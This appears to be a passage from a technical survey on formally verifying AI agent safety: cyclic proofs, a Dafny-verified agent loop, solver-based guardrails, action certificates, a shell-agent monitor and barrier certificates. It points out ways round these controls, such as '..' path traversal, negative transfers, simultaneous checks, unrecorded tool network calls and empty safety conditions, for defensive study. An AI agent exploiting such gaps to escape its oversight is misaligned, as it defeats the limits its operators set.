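1. Let d be a program that lists the theories in T(ω). At turn n, it looks for a counterexample to the conjecture among the numbers up to n. If it finds none, it lists T(n). If it finds one, it lists T(ω + 1) instead. The program can refer to itself in this way for the same reason that q can.
2. Suppose there is a counterexample. Then T(ω), as d describes it, includes T(ω + 1), which has the consistency of T(ω) as an axiom. So T(ω) proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent.
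3. Peano arithmetic can carry out the argument in step 2. Since T(ω + 1) has the consistency of T(ω) as an axiom, it proves that there is no counterexample.

A computer can check this derivation, but the derivation would exist even if the conjecture were false, in which case T(ω + 1) would be inconsistent and would prove everything. If the conjecture is true, d lists exactly T(0), T(1), T(2), …, and the theory is sound, but we can know this only if we know that the conjecture is true. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) describes the general pattern, in which the definition of the axioms gives the natural theory only if the sentence being proved is true. The paper also points out that no single description of ω + 1 works for every true claim of this form, since an algorithm could then list them all.

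Turing conjectured that his sequences would eventually prove every truth of arithmetic. Solomon Feferman refuted this in 1962, but showed that it becomes true if each theory adds a stronger kind of sentence about the one before:

for every number x, if T proves φ(x), then φ(x).

The new axiom resembles the ω-rule. If a theory can show that T proves φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, the axiom lets it conclude that φ holds for every number. *Reducing ω-model reflection to iterated syntactic reflection* (2021) explains that Feferman's proof imitates the computable ω-rule in this way, using a carefully chosen description of the ordinals.

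Pakhomov and colleagues give shorter proofs of Feferman's theorem. One proof turns a claim into a tree that has no infinite branch exactly when the claim is true. Flattening the tree gives an ordering that a program can compute, and extending Peano arithmetic step by step along this ordering proves the claim. However, the ordering is suitable only if it has no infinite descending sequence, which is equivalent to the claim.

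For a true claim with three alternating quantifiers, beginning with "for all", an ordering as short as ω + 1 is enough, and for five quantifiers ω² + 1 is enough. The length of the sequence is therefore a poor measure of how hard a claim is to prove, unless one uses only natural descriptions of the ordinals. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) agrees with Feferman that such completeness results have limited value as a source of knowledge.

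### Folding an infinite proof into a graph

Cohen and Rowe (2018), in *Infinitary and Cyclic Proof Systems for Transitive Closure Logic*, use infinite proofs of a different shape. Their logic is first-order logic with the star. StarE splits a proof into infinitely many cases at once, whereas their rule for using Step∗(x, y) has only two:

- x = y, or
- there is a state z with Step∗(x, z) and Step(z, y).

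The second case contains another star, so the rule can be applied again, and a proof can grow infinitely tall.

For the payment agent, we assume Step∗(*start*, y) and want to prove p ≤ a in y. The first case covers runs of zero steps, and each further use of the rule covers runs that are one step longer.

These cases are the premises of StarE for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, stacked vertically instead of side by side. *Algebraic Proof Theory for Infinitary Action Logic* (Fussner, Santschi and Sierra Miranda, 2025) studies a related logic, which adds division-like operations to the algebra of regular expressions. It shows how to translate proofs with infinitely many premises into infinitely tall proofs, and back.

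The tall proof for the payment agent doesn't need an invariant, but a finite graph can't describe it, because the statement left to prove is different each time. Cohen and Rowe call an infinite proof *cyclic* if it has only finitely many distinct subtrees. One can draw such a proof as a finite graph, with a link back to an earlier point wherever a subtree repeats.

An invariant makes the statement repeat. Let Inv(x) mean that t + p = a in state x.

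1. The statement to prove is "if Inv(x) and Step∗(x, y), then Inv(y)".
2. If x = y, then Inv(y) follows from Inv(x).
3. Otherwise, there is a state z with Step∗(x, z) and Step(z, y). Line 1, with z in place of y, gives Inv(z). This is the link back.
4. Inv(z) and Step(z, y) give Inv(y), by the step test for "approve" and "pay".

Outside the cycle, the start test gives Inv(*start*), so Inv holds in every reachable state. The safety test then gives p ≤ a. The invariant appears in line 1, where the cycle closes, and in line 3, as a lemma about the intermediate state z. If the invariant were p ≤ a, the cycle would still close, but line 4 would fail.

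Cohen and Rowe use the same pattern to turn every application of the induction rule into a cycle. They argue that cyclic proofs suit automation because a search program can unfold the star first and look for a repetition later, whereas the induction rule requires an invariant at the start. This doesn't help much with the payment agent, because unfolding alone never produces a useful repetition.

### Which cycles are sound

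The proof above uses line 1 to prove line 1, so it needs a safeguard like the one in the Circularity rule. Cohen and Rowe's condition is more general, because a graph can contain many overlapping cycles.

A *trace* follows one star formula along a path through the proof. It *progresses* when the two-case rule replaces Step∗(x, y) with Step∗(x, z), because the chain to z is one step shorter. The *global trace condition* requires every infinite path through the graph to have, from some point on, a trace that progresses infinitely often.

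To see why this makes the proof sound, suppose that its conclusion is false in some model. Each rule with a false conclusion has a false premise, so there is an infinite path of false statements. Along this path, the length of the shortest chain that makes the traced star formula true never increases, but it decreases infinitely often, which is impossible for a whole number. Pierre de Fermat used this kind of argument, called *infinite descent*. The argument here depends on the star having its real meaning, since a "chain" of c steps, with c greater than every ordinary number, could get shorter forever.

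Checking each cycle separately is not enough. Suppose two cycles share a point in a proof that tracks two chains, A and B. The first cycle shortens A but replaces B with an arbitrary new chain, and the second shortens B but replaces A. Repeating either cycle alone satisfies the condition. But a path that alternates between them keeps replacing both chains, so it has no trace that progresses forever.

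*On the logical complexity of cyclic arithmetic* (2018) describes an algorithm that covers all infinite paths by constructing two *Büchi automata*, which are finite machines that read infinite sequences. One accepts every infinite path through the graph, and the other accepts only paths with a trace that progresses infinitely often. The proof is correct exactly when the second automaton accepts every path that the first accepts. An algorithm can always decide this, so a cyclic proof is a certificate.

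The check can take a lot of computation, since it is PSPACE-complete, according to *Circular Induction* (2026). *Global Trace Condition for Injective Transition Graphs* (2026) reports that Ikebuchi proved that the trace condition corresponds to *size-change termination*, which is used to prove that a program terminates by testing whether some value would have to decrease forever if the program never stopped. Lee, Jones and Ben-Amram had already shown that this test is PSPACE-complete.

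Some definitions of a proof system require that proofs can be checked in polynomial time, and Cohen and Rowe acknowledge that their system does not meet that standard. They add that checking is manageable for the cyclic proofs that people find in practice. It takes negligible time for the payment agent, whose proof has a single cycle that shortens the chain on every pass. Cycles that come from the induction rule never overlap, so every certificate based on an inductive invariant has a cyclic version that is just as easy to check.

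### Cyclic proofs compared with induction

Cyclic proofs can establish everything that the explicit induction rule can. Cohen and Rowe show that the two methods are equally strong once the axioms of arithmetic are available. They prove this by encoding chains as numbers with Gödel's β function and using an earlier result that cyclic arithmetic and Peano arithmetic have the same theorems.

Cyclic proofs can still use simpler formulas than ordinary induction, because part of the invariant's complexity is in the shape of the graph. *On the logical complexity of cyclic arithmetic* shows that cyclic proofs whose formulas have n alternating blocks of quantifiers can replace ordinary induction on formulas with n + 1 blocks, provided the theorem is not too complex.

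Without arithmetic, it is harder to compare cyclic proof with explicit induction. James Brotherston and Alex Simpson conjectured that the two methods are equally strong in a similar logic, where users define relations by induction. In 2017 Berardi and Tatsuta refuted this with a statement about pairs of numbers, called 2-Hydra, that has a cyclic proof but no proof by the explicit rules, though it has one if the language also includes the relation "less than". In Cohen and Rowe's logic, the star defines that relation from "add 1", so 2-Hydra does not separate the two methods there. In 2018 they left open whether the methods are equally strong in their logic without arithmetic.

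Cyclic proofs cannot establish every valid sentence with the star, because an algorithm can check these proofs and the star can specify arithmetic exactly. From the axioms of arithmetic, cyclic proofs establish no more than Peano arithmetic does. So if ZFC is consistent, the program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC is safe, but no cyclic proof from those axioms can show that it is.

Cohen and Rowe's infinite proofs, by contrast, establish every valid sentence. As with Shoenfield's theorem, a program can generate, for any sentence, a tree that is a correct proof exactly when the sentence is valid. But the automata can check the trace condition only for trees that can be represented as a finite graph.

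### Searching for cyclic proofs without lemmas

Line 3 of the payment agent's proof introduces Inv(z) as a lemma, which requires the *cut* rule. Automatic provers try to avoid cut, because a lemma could be any formula at all. Cohen and Rowe's infinite proofs never need cut, but cyclic proofs sometimes do. Das and Girlando (2022), in *Cyclic Proofs, Hypersequents, and Transitive Closure Logic*, show that without cut, Cohen and Rowe's cyclic system cannot prove even this basic law:

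(α ∪ β)∗ = α∗ ; (β ; α∗)∗.

If α is "approve" and β is "pay", the law means that any sequence of approvals and payments consists of zero or more approvals, followed by blocks that each contain one payment and then zero or more approvals. Cyclic systems designed for PDL or for *Kleene algebra*, the algebra of such expressions, can prove the law without cut.

Das and Girlando trace the problem to intermediate states. The expression β ; α∗ translates into first-order logic as "there is a state z such that a β-step leads to z and α-steps lead on from z". With Cohen and Rowe's rules, one must choose a particular z before working on the two parts. The systems for PDL and Kleene algebra in effect allow reasoning inside "there is" and "and" without choosing a z.

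To allow this in the logic with the star, Das and Girlando replace ordinary *sequents*, which are finite sets of formulas, with *hypersequents*. A hypersequent contains several groups of formulas, and each group can have its own unspecified elements such as z. The new system proves every valid formula of PDL without cut, but it needs a more complicated trace condition and a longer proof of soundness.

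### The star and the fixpoint operator

Another way to avoid infinitely many premises is to describe repetition less precisely. *Abstract interpretation* is a method of program analysis that replaces sets of states with simpler descriptions, such as one interval for each variable. *The Program Logic of Abstract Interpretation* (Baldan, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) turns it into APPL, a proof system in the style of Hoare logic.

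APPL has two operators for repeating a program r. The star, r∗, combines the results of running r zero times, once, twice and so on. The fixpoint operator, fix(r), gives the strongest inductive invariant that the chosen descriptions can express, which is the smallest description that covers the starting states and that r preserves. The two operators agree for exact sets of states, but with coarser descriptions fix(r) may include more states than r∗.

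The rule for the star needs a premise for each number of repetitions. The main rule for the fixpoint needs only the premise that r preserves a description h to conclude that fix(r) does too. Baldan and colleagues prove that APPL is relatively complete, provided the language for descriptions is expressive enough. This remains true without the infinitary rule if programs use only the fixpoint operator, but not if they also use the star.

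Their counterexample is a program with one variable, x, which starts at 0. At each step the program can add 2 to x, or subtract 2 if x is odd. The only possible values are 0, 2, 4 and so on, so x is never negative. Suppose the available descriptions are intervals.

- **With the star**, the results after zero, one and two repetitions are [0, 0], [2, 2] and [4, 4]. The smallest interval that contains all the results is [0, +∞], which proves the safety claim.
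- **With the fixpoint**, the analysis begins with [0, 0] and extends it to [0, 2], the smallest interval that contains both 0 and 2. This interval also contains 1, which is odd, so the next interval has to include −1. The interval keeps growing in both directions until it is [−∞, +∞], which excludes nothing.

The finitary rules cannot prove the better result for the star either. The intervals lose precision because they cannot exclude odd numbers. "x is even and not negative" is an inductive invariant, so if the descriptions could express it, the fixpoint rule would prove the claim from a single premise.

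Splitting a proof into cases can recover some precision. In another example, x goes from −4 up to 5, and z stores the square of x before each increase. Standard interval analysis treats the two factors in x × x as unrelated, so it concludes only that z is between −16 and 16. With separate cases for x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0, APPL proves that z is between 0 and 16, the best possible interval. The splitting rule allows any number of cases, even infinitely many, so removing the star does not by itself make every proof finite. In the version of APPL that corresponds to ordinary abstract interpretation, the splitting rule is redundant, and the remaining rules for the fixpoint have finitely many premises.

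Intervals cannot relate one counter to another, so the payment agent needs more expressive descriptions. *Octagons*, which limit the sums and differences of pairs of variables, can express p ≤ a but not t + p = a. After two steps the agent may be in state (2, 2, 0) or (1, 0, 1), and every octagon that contains both also contains (1, 1, 1). From there, one payment leads to the unsafe state (1, 0, 2), so no octagon is an inductive invariant for this agent. *Convex polyhedra* allow any linear equation or inequality, including t + p = a, so the fixpoint rule needs only the usual step test when it uses them.

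## PocketFlow: a machine-checked proof about an agent framework

An inductive invariant can certify an agent framework, as one certified the payment agent, because the framework is an ordinary program even if the language model it calls is unpredictable. Moon and Varshney did this for PocketFlow, an open-source framework of about 100 lines. They proved that its main loop carries out only permitted actions, whatever the language model outputs, and they know of no earlier proof of this kind for an agent framework.

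A PocketFlow workflow is a directed graph. Each node does one job, such as calling the model, and then outputs an action. The framework follows the edge labelled with that action and runs the next node. Larger frameworks such as LangChain and LangGraph have a similar loop at their core.

The proof is in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer annotates the code with conditions such as loop invariants, and Dafny turns them into formulas for an automatic solver, as *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains. Dafny can also translate a verified program into Python. The guarantee applies to the Python loop generated this way, not to the ordinary PocketFlow package.

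### The model as an arbitrary choice

The Dafny code represents the language model as a procedure that may return any action of the permitted type. Verification researchers call such an unconstrained value *havoc*. PocketFlow's verified interface has four types of action, so the proof must cover every value of each type.

If A is the set of these typed actions, the step test for an invariant I becomes:

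for every state s, every action a in A and every state s′ that a can lead to from s, if I(s) then I(s′).

Because the proof covers "every action a in A", it needs no theory of how the model chooses. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) handles unpredictable behaviour in an equivalent way. In its proofs, an oracle supplies every uncertain outcome. Once the oracle is fixed, the run is deterministic, and the proof must hold for every possible oracle.

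In their ICML abstract, Moon and Varshney write that the framework must enforce the policy "for every possible AI output". The theorem is slightly narrower, because the proof starts after a parser has turned the model's text into a typed action for the verified loop. It wouldn't cover a parser that ran part of the text as code.

### Three rules

The policy for PocketFlow has three rules:

- The agent may read only files inside its workspace.
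- It may call only tools on an allowlist.
- It may take a step only while the step count is within a fixed limit.

The theorem establishes that in every state of every valid run, all the recorded reads and tool calls obey the rules and the step count is at most the limit. The workspace, the allowlist and the limit are constants that can have any value, so one proof covers every configuration. An exhaustive search could not do this, because the limit can be any number and a file path can be any string.

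These rules are modest. If a payment tool is on the allowlist, the agent may pay anyone at every step without any approval. The same method could enforce p ≤ a if someone first added the counters to the state and the rule to the policy.

The exact wording of the rule about files also matters. The condition in Moon and Varshney's printed theorem is that each path *starts with* the workspace's path. If the workspace is /work, the path /work/../secrets.txt meets this condition, but the file is outside the workspace because ".." means "go up one folder". The rule therefore protects files outside the workspace only if other code resolves the path first. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent harness written in Lean, with a theorem that excludes such paths. That theorem covers only the text of the path, so the harness checks at run time for symbolic links inside the workspace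 that point outside it.

### Matching the program to a simpler system

Moon and Varshney describe the framework as two transition systems. The *abstract* system expresses the policy in a simple form, and the *concrete* system follows the dispatch loop. A *refinement* proof shows that the abstract system can match every step of the concrete one.

For example, real software for the payment agent would probably keep a list of approvals, each marked as used or unused, and a log of payments. We can match a state of this software to (a, t, p), where a is the number of approvals in the list, t is the number of those still unused, and p is the number of payments in the log. When the software adds an approval, the counters take the step "approve". When it marks an approval as used and logs a payment, the counters take the step "pay". When it rejects a request, the counters don't change. Since p never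 exceeds a, the log never has more payments than the list has approvals.

For PocketFlow, the proof also matches *events*, which record what a step does to the outside world, such as reading a file. It has to establish three conditions:

1. The start states match.
2. Suppose an abstract state x matches a concrete state y, and an action takes y to y′. Then the same action can take x to some x′ that matches y′, and the two steps produce matching events.
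3. If an abstract step obeys the abstract policy, the matching concrete step obeys the concrete policy.

The rest of the proof is by induction. For any run of the concrete system, whatever actions the model chose, condition 1 provides an abstract start state. Condition 2 then provides an abstract step with the same action for each concrete step in turn, so after n steps there is a matching abstract run of n steps. Dafny has separately proved, with an inductive invariant, that abstract steps obey the policy for every choice of action. By condition 3, the concrete steps obey it too.

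Every step of the program must have a counterpart in the abstract system, but the abstract system may have behaviour that the program lacks. The witness circuits in the hardware competition depended on the same one-way matching.

The Dafny proof relies mainly on two lemmas, one about the start state and one about a single step, and neither refers to the length of a run. The single-step lemma also uses an invariant, which includes the fact that the length of the recorded history matches the step count.

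### Generating the specification and the proof

Writing the two systems, the policy and the matching is slow for an unfamiliar framework, so Moon and Varshney built a pipeline, itself a PocketFlow workflow, in which two Claude models read a workflow's code and write the Dafny files. If the models make a mistake in the proof, Dafny rejects it. A mistake in the specification is more dangerous, because Dafny may accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

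One such mistake is a specification that only describes what the code already does, so faulty code satisfies it too. To prevent this, the pipeline derives the safety property from a description of the interface and a trusted template, without access to the code. A later stage uses the code to build the transition systems but cannot weaken the property.

Each specification must also pass three tests before the final verification:

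- Dafny can parse it and check its types within 30 seconds.
- Verification fails if the pipeline removes the substance of the invariant and empties the proofs. If it still succeeded, the specification would demand almost nothing.
- Verification fails if a language model inserts a plausible error into the proof file.

Moon and Varshney tried the pipeline on two workflows, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. They made four runs, some with the code hidden from the stage that derives the property and some with it visible. Every path through the workflows passed the three tests, and Dafny completed every proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path. Generating the specification and proof used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run. Runs with the code visible used 25 to 56% more tokens than runs with it hidden.

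### A safety condition about an empty list

One specification for the document workflow passed every test although part of its safety condition was empty. The workflow keeps a list of the documents it has read, and it may read only documents on an allowlist. The template had no field for documents, and its closest equivalent was a list of tool calls with an allowlist of tools.

When the models could not see the code, they used the tool fields for documents, so reading a document counted as a tool call. The names were wrong, but the resulting theorem meant that the agent reads only permitted documents. When the models could see the code, they recognised that documents were not tools and left the list of tool calls empty at every step. The safety condition still required every tool call on the list to be permitted, which is always true of an empty list, so the theorem did not restrict which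 documents the agent could read.

The same mistake could happen with the payment agent. Suppose the Dafny version of "pay" subtracts 1 from t but forgets to add 1 to p. Then p is always 0, and p ≤ a passes the start, step and safety tests without any other condition. The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that an agent that makes real payments is safe.

The pipeline's tests missed the problem because they damaged the part of the proof that deals with the workflow's steps and history, and that part was sound. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each list in the safety condition is non-empty in some reachable state. This is easier to prove than safety, because one run that adds something to the list is enough. For the payment agent, the run "approve, pay" should end with p = 1, but in the mistaken version it ends with p = 0. The check would catch a condition whose list is always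 empty, but not one that restricts the wrong thing.

### The trusted base

The *trusted base* is everything that the proof doesn't check but that must be right for a certificate's guarantee to hold. For PocketFlow, it includes the policy, the definitions that match states and events, the parser, the short piece of code that passes actions to the verified loop, and Dafny's verifier and compiler. It doesn't include the language model, its training or its prompts.

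The largest assumption is that the agent can affect the world only through actions that are recorded as events and checked against the rules. If a tool's Python code opens its own network connection, no event records it and no rule applies. A shell is an extreme case, because a single permitted "run this command" can do almost anything. The theorem is therefore more useful when the agent's interface is narrow.

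The concrete transition system is still a mathematical object. No proof connects it to the behaviour of the Python interpreter, the operating system or the hardware, and it doesn't model concurrency or timing. Moon and Varshney tested the generated Python with mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, and the code recorded only the permitted ones. This is evidence that the translation works, but not a proof. *PerMIT* (2026), which uses Lean to verify protections for agents' long-term memory, has the same limit, because Lean checks statements about a model of the harness, not whether the deployed harness matches the model.

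The method cannot rule out harms that depend on what a text means. If the agent may send emails, the framework can restrict the recipients and the number of messages, but it cannot prevent a message from deceiving its reader, because deception is not a property of typed actions.

Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee, unlike trust in a model's good behaviour, doesn't weaken as models become more capable. This is true of the theorem, which covers every action a model could choose. But the guarantee also relies on unproved assumptions about the trusted base, such as the parser and the operating system. A more capable model is more likely to find a bug in these components, so the assumptions may become riskier.

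### Refusing actions that lead to unsafe states

Two designs from May 2026 check actions while the agent runs, instead of proving a theorem about a particular framework in advance. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model must state each action in a fixed format. Fixed rules translate the action into logic, and the solver Z3 checks whether the action, the current state and a set of safety axioms contradict one another. If they do, the guardrail blocks the action.

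Checking one step at a time can cover runs of any length, by induction. The start state is safe. A blocked action leaves the state unchanged, and a permitted one leads to a state that the guardrail has found to be safe. So every step from a safe state ends in a safe state, whatever the agent was like before the guardrail was added.

For the payment agent, p ≤ a failed that test on its own. A guardrail that refuses any payment that takes p above a would make p ≤ a inductive, so nobody would have to discover t + p = a. The guardrail would also make the faulty agent safe, by refusing the second payment on a single approval.

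Wu and colleagues give an example with a daily transfer limit of 500. The state consists of the total o transferred so far, the limit ℓ and the agent's privilege level, which starts at 1. The axioms require that o ≤ ℓ, and that ℓ stay at 500 unless the privilege level is at least 10. If the agent tries three transfers of 200, the first two bring o to 400. The third would bring o to 600, so the guardrail blocks it. A guardrail that checked each transfer separately would allow all three.

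*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) observes that a single call rarely reveals a harmful sequence. A transfer may be dangerous because of where the payee's details came from, and a deletion because nobody approved it. The guardrail's state must therefore record whatever history the rules depend on, as the total o does here.

The theorem of Wu and colleagues assumes that the agent cannot bypass the guardrail or alter the axioms or the recorded state. It also assumes that each action does exactly what its translation specifies and that the recorded state is current. If two transfers of 300 are checked at the same moment, both checks may read o = 0 and pass, and the total becomes 600. Finally, the theorem assumes that the state cannot become unsafe on its own. If a manager can withdraw an approval, p may come to exceed a without any action for the guardrail to refuse.

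Z3 also checks only whether the state, the action and the axioms can be satisfied together. This is enough if the action completely determines the next state. If the action allows more than one next state, Z3 may find a safe one when the real one is unsafe.

The transfer example, as printed, has such a gap. Its rules for changing the limit specify the new limit and the total, but not the new privilege level. Read literally, the rules let the solver set the level to 10 and approve the change. Wu and colleagues evidently intend the level to stay at 1, since they assume this in their argument. It is safer to check whether the action could lead to *any* state that violates the axioms, and to permit the action only if the answer is no.

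In the transfer tests, the guardrail made no errors with the five models that produced valid runs, and the solver took 0.44 milliseconds on average. Wu and colleagues present these tests as illustrations rather than a benchmark, and they acknowledge that the guardrail enforces only the axioms someone has written. For instance, the printed rules don't require transfers to be positive. Unless the format check rejects negative amounts, a transfer of −400 would lower the recorded total and allow another 400 to be transferred.

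### Certificates for actions and for finished runs

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) attaches a Lean certificate to each action. The certificate contains the action, the states before and after it, a precondition and a postcondition. It also contains proofs that both conditions hold and that the action leads from the first state to the second. A certificate for a whole run is a list of these certificates, in which each action starts from the state where the previous one ended.

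In the simplified version that Koomullil prints, the certificate includes its own conditions. A condition that is always true would let any action pass, which is another form of empty specification. The software that checks certificates must therefore require conditions from the company's policy, not just any the model supplies.

Koomullil tested the precondition checks on five file-management tasks. GPT-5 refused over 95% of the malicious instructions in a preliminary trial, so Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe actions directly. The checks blocked 12 of them, short of the 95% target, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked 5. The checks blocked none of the six legitimate deletions and similar changes. Of the six unsafe actions that got through, five were deletions within a limit of five, and the checks blocked the sixth deletion. The other moved a recently changed file, which no rule for that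 task prohibited. Lean's results were correct in all six cases, because the actions satisfied every written condition.

The Lean theorem about these run certificates uses no axioms. Koomullil explains that this means Lean's kernel can verify the proof by computation alone, not that a condition such as "the user owns this file" captures what makes a deletion safe.

A certificate for a finished run also doesn't certify the agent. When the faulty payment agent approves once and pays twice, only the second payment leads to an unsafe state. A run that stops after the first payment can therefore have a valid certificate, but that certificate doesn't cover the second payment.

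Run certificates can protect all runs if the software refuses to carry out any action without one. The guarantee then comes from the refusal, by the same induction as for the guardrail. In Koomullil's design, the software checks the precondition, performs the action and then checks the postcondition. For a wired payment, it would detect a failed postcondition only after sending the money. The precondition must therefore be strong enough to guarantee a safe result, or the software must hold back the payment until both checks are complete.

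### A monitor with a proof about every run

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) combines checks on each action with a proof about runs of every length. Its monitor is for agents that use a shell, where PocketFlow's method would guarantee very little. The monitor runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back outgoing network requests. It uses the command's calls to the operating system to infer a sequence of abstract actions, each of one of eleven types, such as "read" or "copy". If the policy permits these actions, the monitor makes the changes permanent and releases the requests.

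The monitor labels data as Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, and records the highest label among the data the agent has seen. One of its seven invariants is that an agent that starts without Secret data never sees any. Part of the proof considers a single step. Only reading a resource or receiving network data can raise the agent's recorded label, and the new label is the higher of the old one and the data's. The policy forbids both actions for Secret data, so if the agent's label is at most Sensitive before a step, it is at most Sensitive afterwards. The full theorem also covers Secret data that the agent first copies to another file, so its proof must also show that data keeps its label when copied.

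A language model wrote the proofs for all seven invariants, and Lean checked them. The proofs are useful even though the monitor already checks every action, because the policy's 24 rules are about individual actions, and it isn't obvious that together they prevent every forbidden sequence.

Eisenach and colleagues have no comparable theorem about whole sessions. They proved properties of individual checks in their harness, such as the file-path check, and argue informally that the checks work together. To prove this, they would need an invariant that every step of the harness preserves, including steps that no single check covers.

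The theorems of Sistla and colleagues cover whole runs of abstract actions. They hold for real commands only if the monitor infers the right actions. That inference is part of the trusted base, along with the Linux kernel, the tracing software, the network proxy and Lean itself. The monitor is deliberately conservative. If a script reads one file and then writes another, the monitor assumes that data passed between them. It also blocks shared memory and another mechanism that can move data without the system calls it watches.

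To test the inference, Sistla and colleagues generated sequences of file operations with known data flows and carried out each one with randomly chosen commands. They compared the monitor's labels and verdicts with the correct ones. The tests exposed errors, including a failure to track hard links, which give one file several names. They fixed these errors, but no proof rules out others.

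## Agents whose environment has to be modelled or measured

The proofs about PocketFlow and Tether's monitor concern software, which has written rules. An agent that heats a building or calls another company's payment service acts on an environment whose rules are unwritten or unpublished. To prove a safety claim about such an agent, someone must first supply the step relation, either as equations from physics or as probabilities estimated from past behaviour. A finite proof can then cover every run of the model, but the model may describe the environment incorrectly.

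### Barrier certificates

Temperature and position change continuously, so no state has a "next" state and the step test needs a new form. A *barrier certificate* is a function B that assigns a number to each state x. If the state changes at the rate dx/dt = f(x), B must meet three conditions:

- B(x) ≥ 0 at every start state.
- B(x) < 0 at every unsafe state.
- ∇B(x) · f(x) > 0 wherever B(x) = 0.

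The gradient ∇B(x) is the rate at which B changes in each direction, so the product in the last condition is the rate at which B changes as the system moves. The condition means B is rising whenever it equals 0.

Suppose a run led from a start state to an unsafe one. B would go from 0 or more to below 0, and since it changes continuously, there would be a last moment when it was 0 before it turned negative. But B is rising at that moment, so it is above 0 just afterwards, which is a contradiction. The argument works for runs of any duration and does not require solving the equations of motion.

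For example, suppose an AI agent controls the heater in a room. The temperature T is between 15 and 25 °C at the start, and anything above 30 °C is unsafe. It is 15 °C outside, and each minute the room loses a tenth of the difference between inside and outside. The heater adds u degrees per minute, where the agent may choose any u from 0 to 1 at any time:

dT/dt = −0.1 × (T − 15) + u.

Let B = 30 − T, where T is the room's temperature in °C. B is at least 5 at the start and negative in every unsafe state. It is 0 only at 30 °C. At that temperature the room loses 1.5 degrees per minute and the heater can add at most 1, so B rises by at least 0.5 per minute. The room therefore never gets hotter than 30 °C, whatever the agent does with the heater.

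The proof applies to the real room only if the numbers in the equation are accurate. If it is 22 °C outside, a room at 30 °C loses only 0.8 degrees per minute, so the heater at full power pushes the temperature past the limit. The certificate is still valid for the original equation, but that equation no longer describes the room.

It also matters that B is *strictly* increasing at the barrier. Suppose a state x starts at −1 and moves right, with dx/dt = 1, towards an unsafe region at x ≥ 1. The function B = −x³ is positive at the start and negative in the unsafe region, and its rate of change is zero at the barrier, x = 0. B would therefore pass a test that required only that it not fall at the barrier, yet the system crosses the barrier and reaches the unsafe region.

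When a system moves in separate steps, a step could jump over the barrier without landing on it. The last condition then has to cover every state on the safe side, so that if B(x) ≥ 0 before a step, B is still at least 0 after it. This makes "B(x) ≥ 0" an inductive invariant. For the payment agent, B = a − t − p works, since B ≥ 0 is the invariant p + t ≤ a rearranged.

### Language models that propose barriers

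A barrier is usually much easier to check than to find. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model, GPT-5.6, to propose a formula for B and, if the system needs a controller, a formula for that too. The software turns the conditions into separate statements to prove and tests them at several thousand sampled states. If the candidate passes, the software sends each statement to automatic solvers or to a second language-model agent that writes proofs in Lean. It returns any counterexample or failed proof to the first model, which can make up to five proposals in 40 minutes.

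In one of their examples, the state is a point (x₁, x₂) that starts within 0.6 of the origin and must stay out of a disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). The equations of motion include a cosine. The model proposed

B = 1 − x₁² − x₂²,

so the barrier is a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and a controller that pushes the point back towards the centre. Solvers confirmed that the controller stays within its limits, that the start states are inside the circle and that the unsafe disc is outside it. The condition at the barrier was harder. Two solvers could not handle the cosine, another needed a bounded region, and the only one left ran out of time after 30 seconds. The Lean agent failed twice, on a missing name and a misapplied lemma, and then proved that B rises at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle.

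Cao and colleagues tested the method on 105 systems, 80 of them from earlier literature. It certified 81, including 45 of the 54 whose task was to avoid unsafe states. The other tasks concerned stability or finding a region that the system never leaves. The method certified 63 of the 81 without feedback. It certified 57 systems when only solvers checked candidates and 60 when only Lean did. Using both helps because solvers are quick with polynomials, while Lean can use known facts about functions such as the cosine.

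Earlier tools could attempt 51 of the systems and certified 19 by their own criteria. Some of these tools ignored a small region around the point where the system should settle, or accepted approximate answers from a solver. Only 11 of the 19 certificates met the exact conditions. LLM2Cert certified 40 of the 51 but failed on two that an earlier tool had certified by its own criteria.

The 24 failures are weak evidence about whether those systems are safe. In six cases the model produced no usable candidate before the deadline. The other 18 reached Lean, and most of those ended in a timeout or an invalid proof, including one where the model's provider limited the rate of requests. Longer searches might settle some cases. Others may need a different kind of formula, as the payment agent needed one with addition. One source of the benchmark, a 2026 paper by Liu and Fitzsimmons, presents a system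 that always settles at one point although no polynomial can certify this.

A successful certificate also depends on several things that Lean did not check. Solvers settled 253 of the 296 statements behind the 81 certificates, so a user has to trust the solvers as well as Lean. For some systems, the safety claim applies only while a run stays within a stated region. Most importantly, the benchmark supplies the equations, which contain no randomness. The controller is a fixed formula that the language model wrote in advance, and the model makes no decisions during a run. LLM2Cert therefore verifies one particular controller, whereas the heater's barrier covers every choice the agent can make.

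### Estimating the environment from logs

Nobody has equations for a file server that sometimes fails or a payment service that sometimes repeats a transfer, so Baheri and Wei use logs of past tasks to estimate how such an environment behaves. They place a filter between the agent and its tools. For each combination of yes-or-no facts, the filter lists the types of tool call that the agent may make. The list always includes HALT, which ends the task and hands control to a person.

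The method relies on four assumptions:

- **The facts are sufficient.** Given the current facts and the agent's action, earlier history doesn't change the probabilities of what happens next.
- **Harm is permanent.** An unsafe state stays unsafe, so reaching one at any time during the task counts.
- **Stopping is always possible and safe.** This is reasonable for a file server but not for a drone in flight.
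- **The environment treats all agents alike.** A supplier who learns to exploit a particular model would violate this.

The first assumption can fail for the payment agent. Suppose the only recorded fact is whether t is above 0. After a payment, t may or may not still be above 0, depending on how many approvals the manager granted earlier. The record before the payment is the same in both cases, so it is not enough to predict whether t will be above 0 afterwards.

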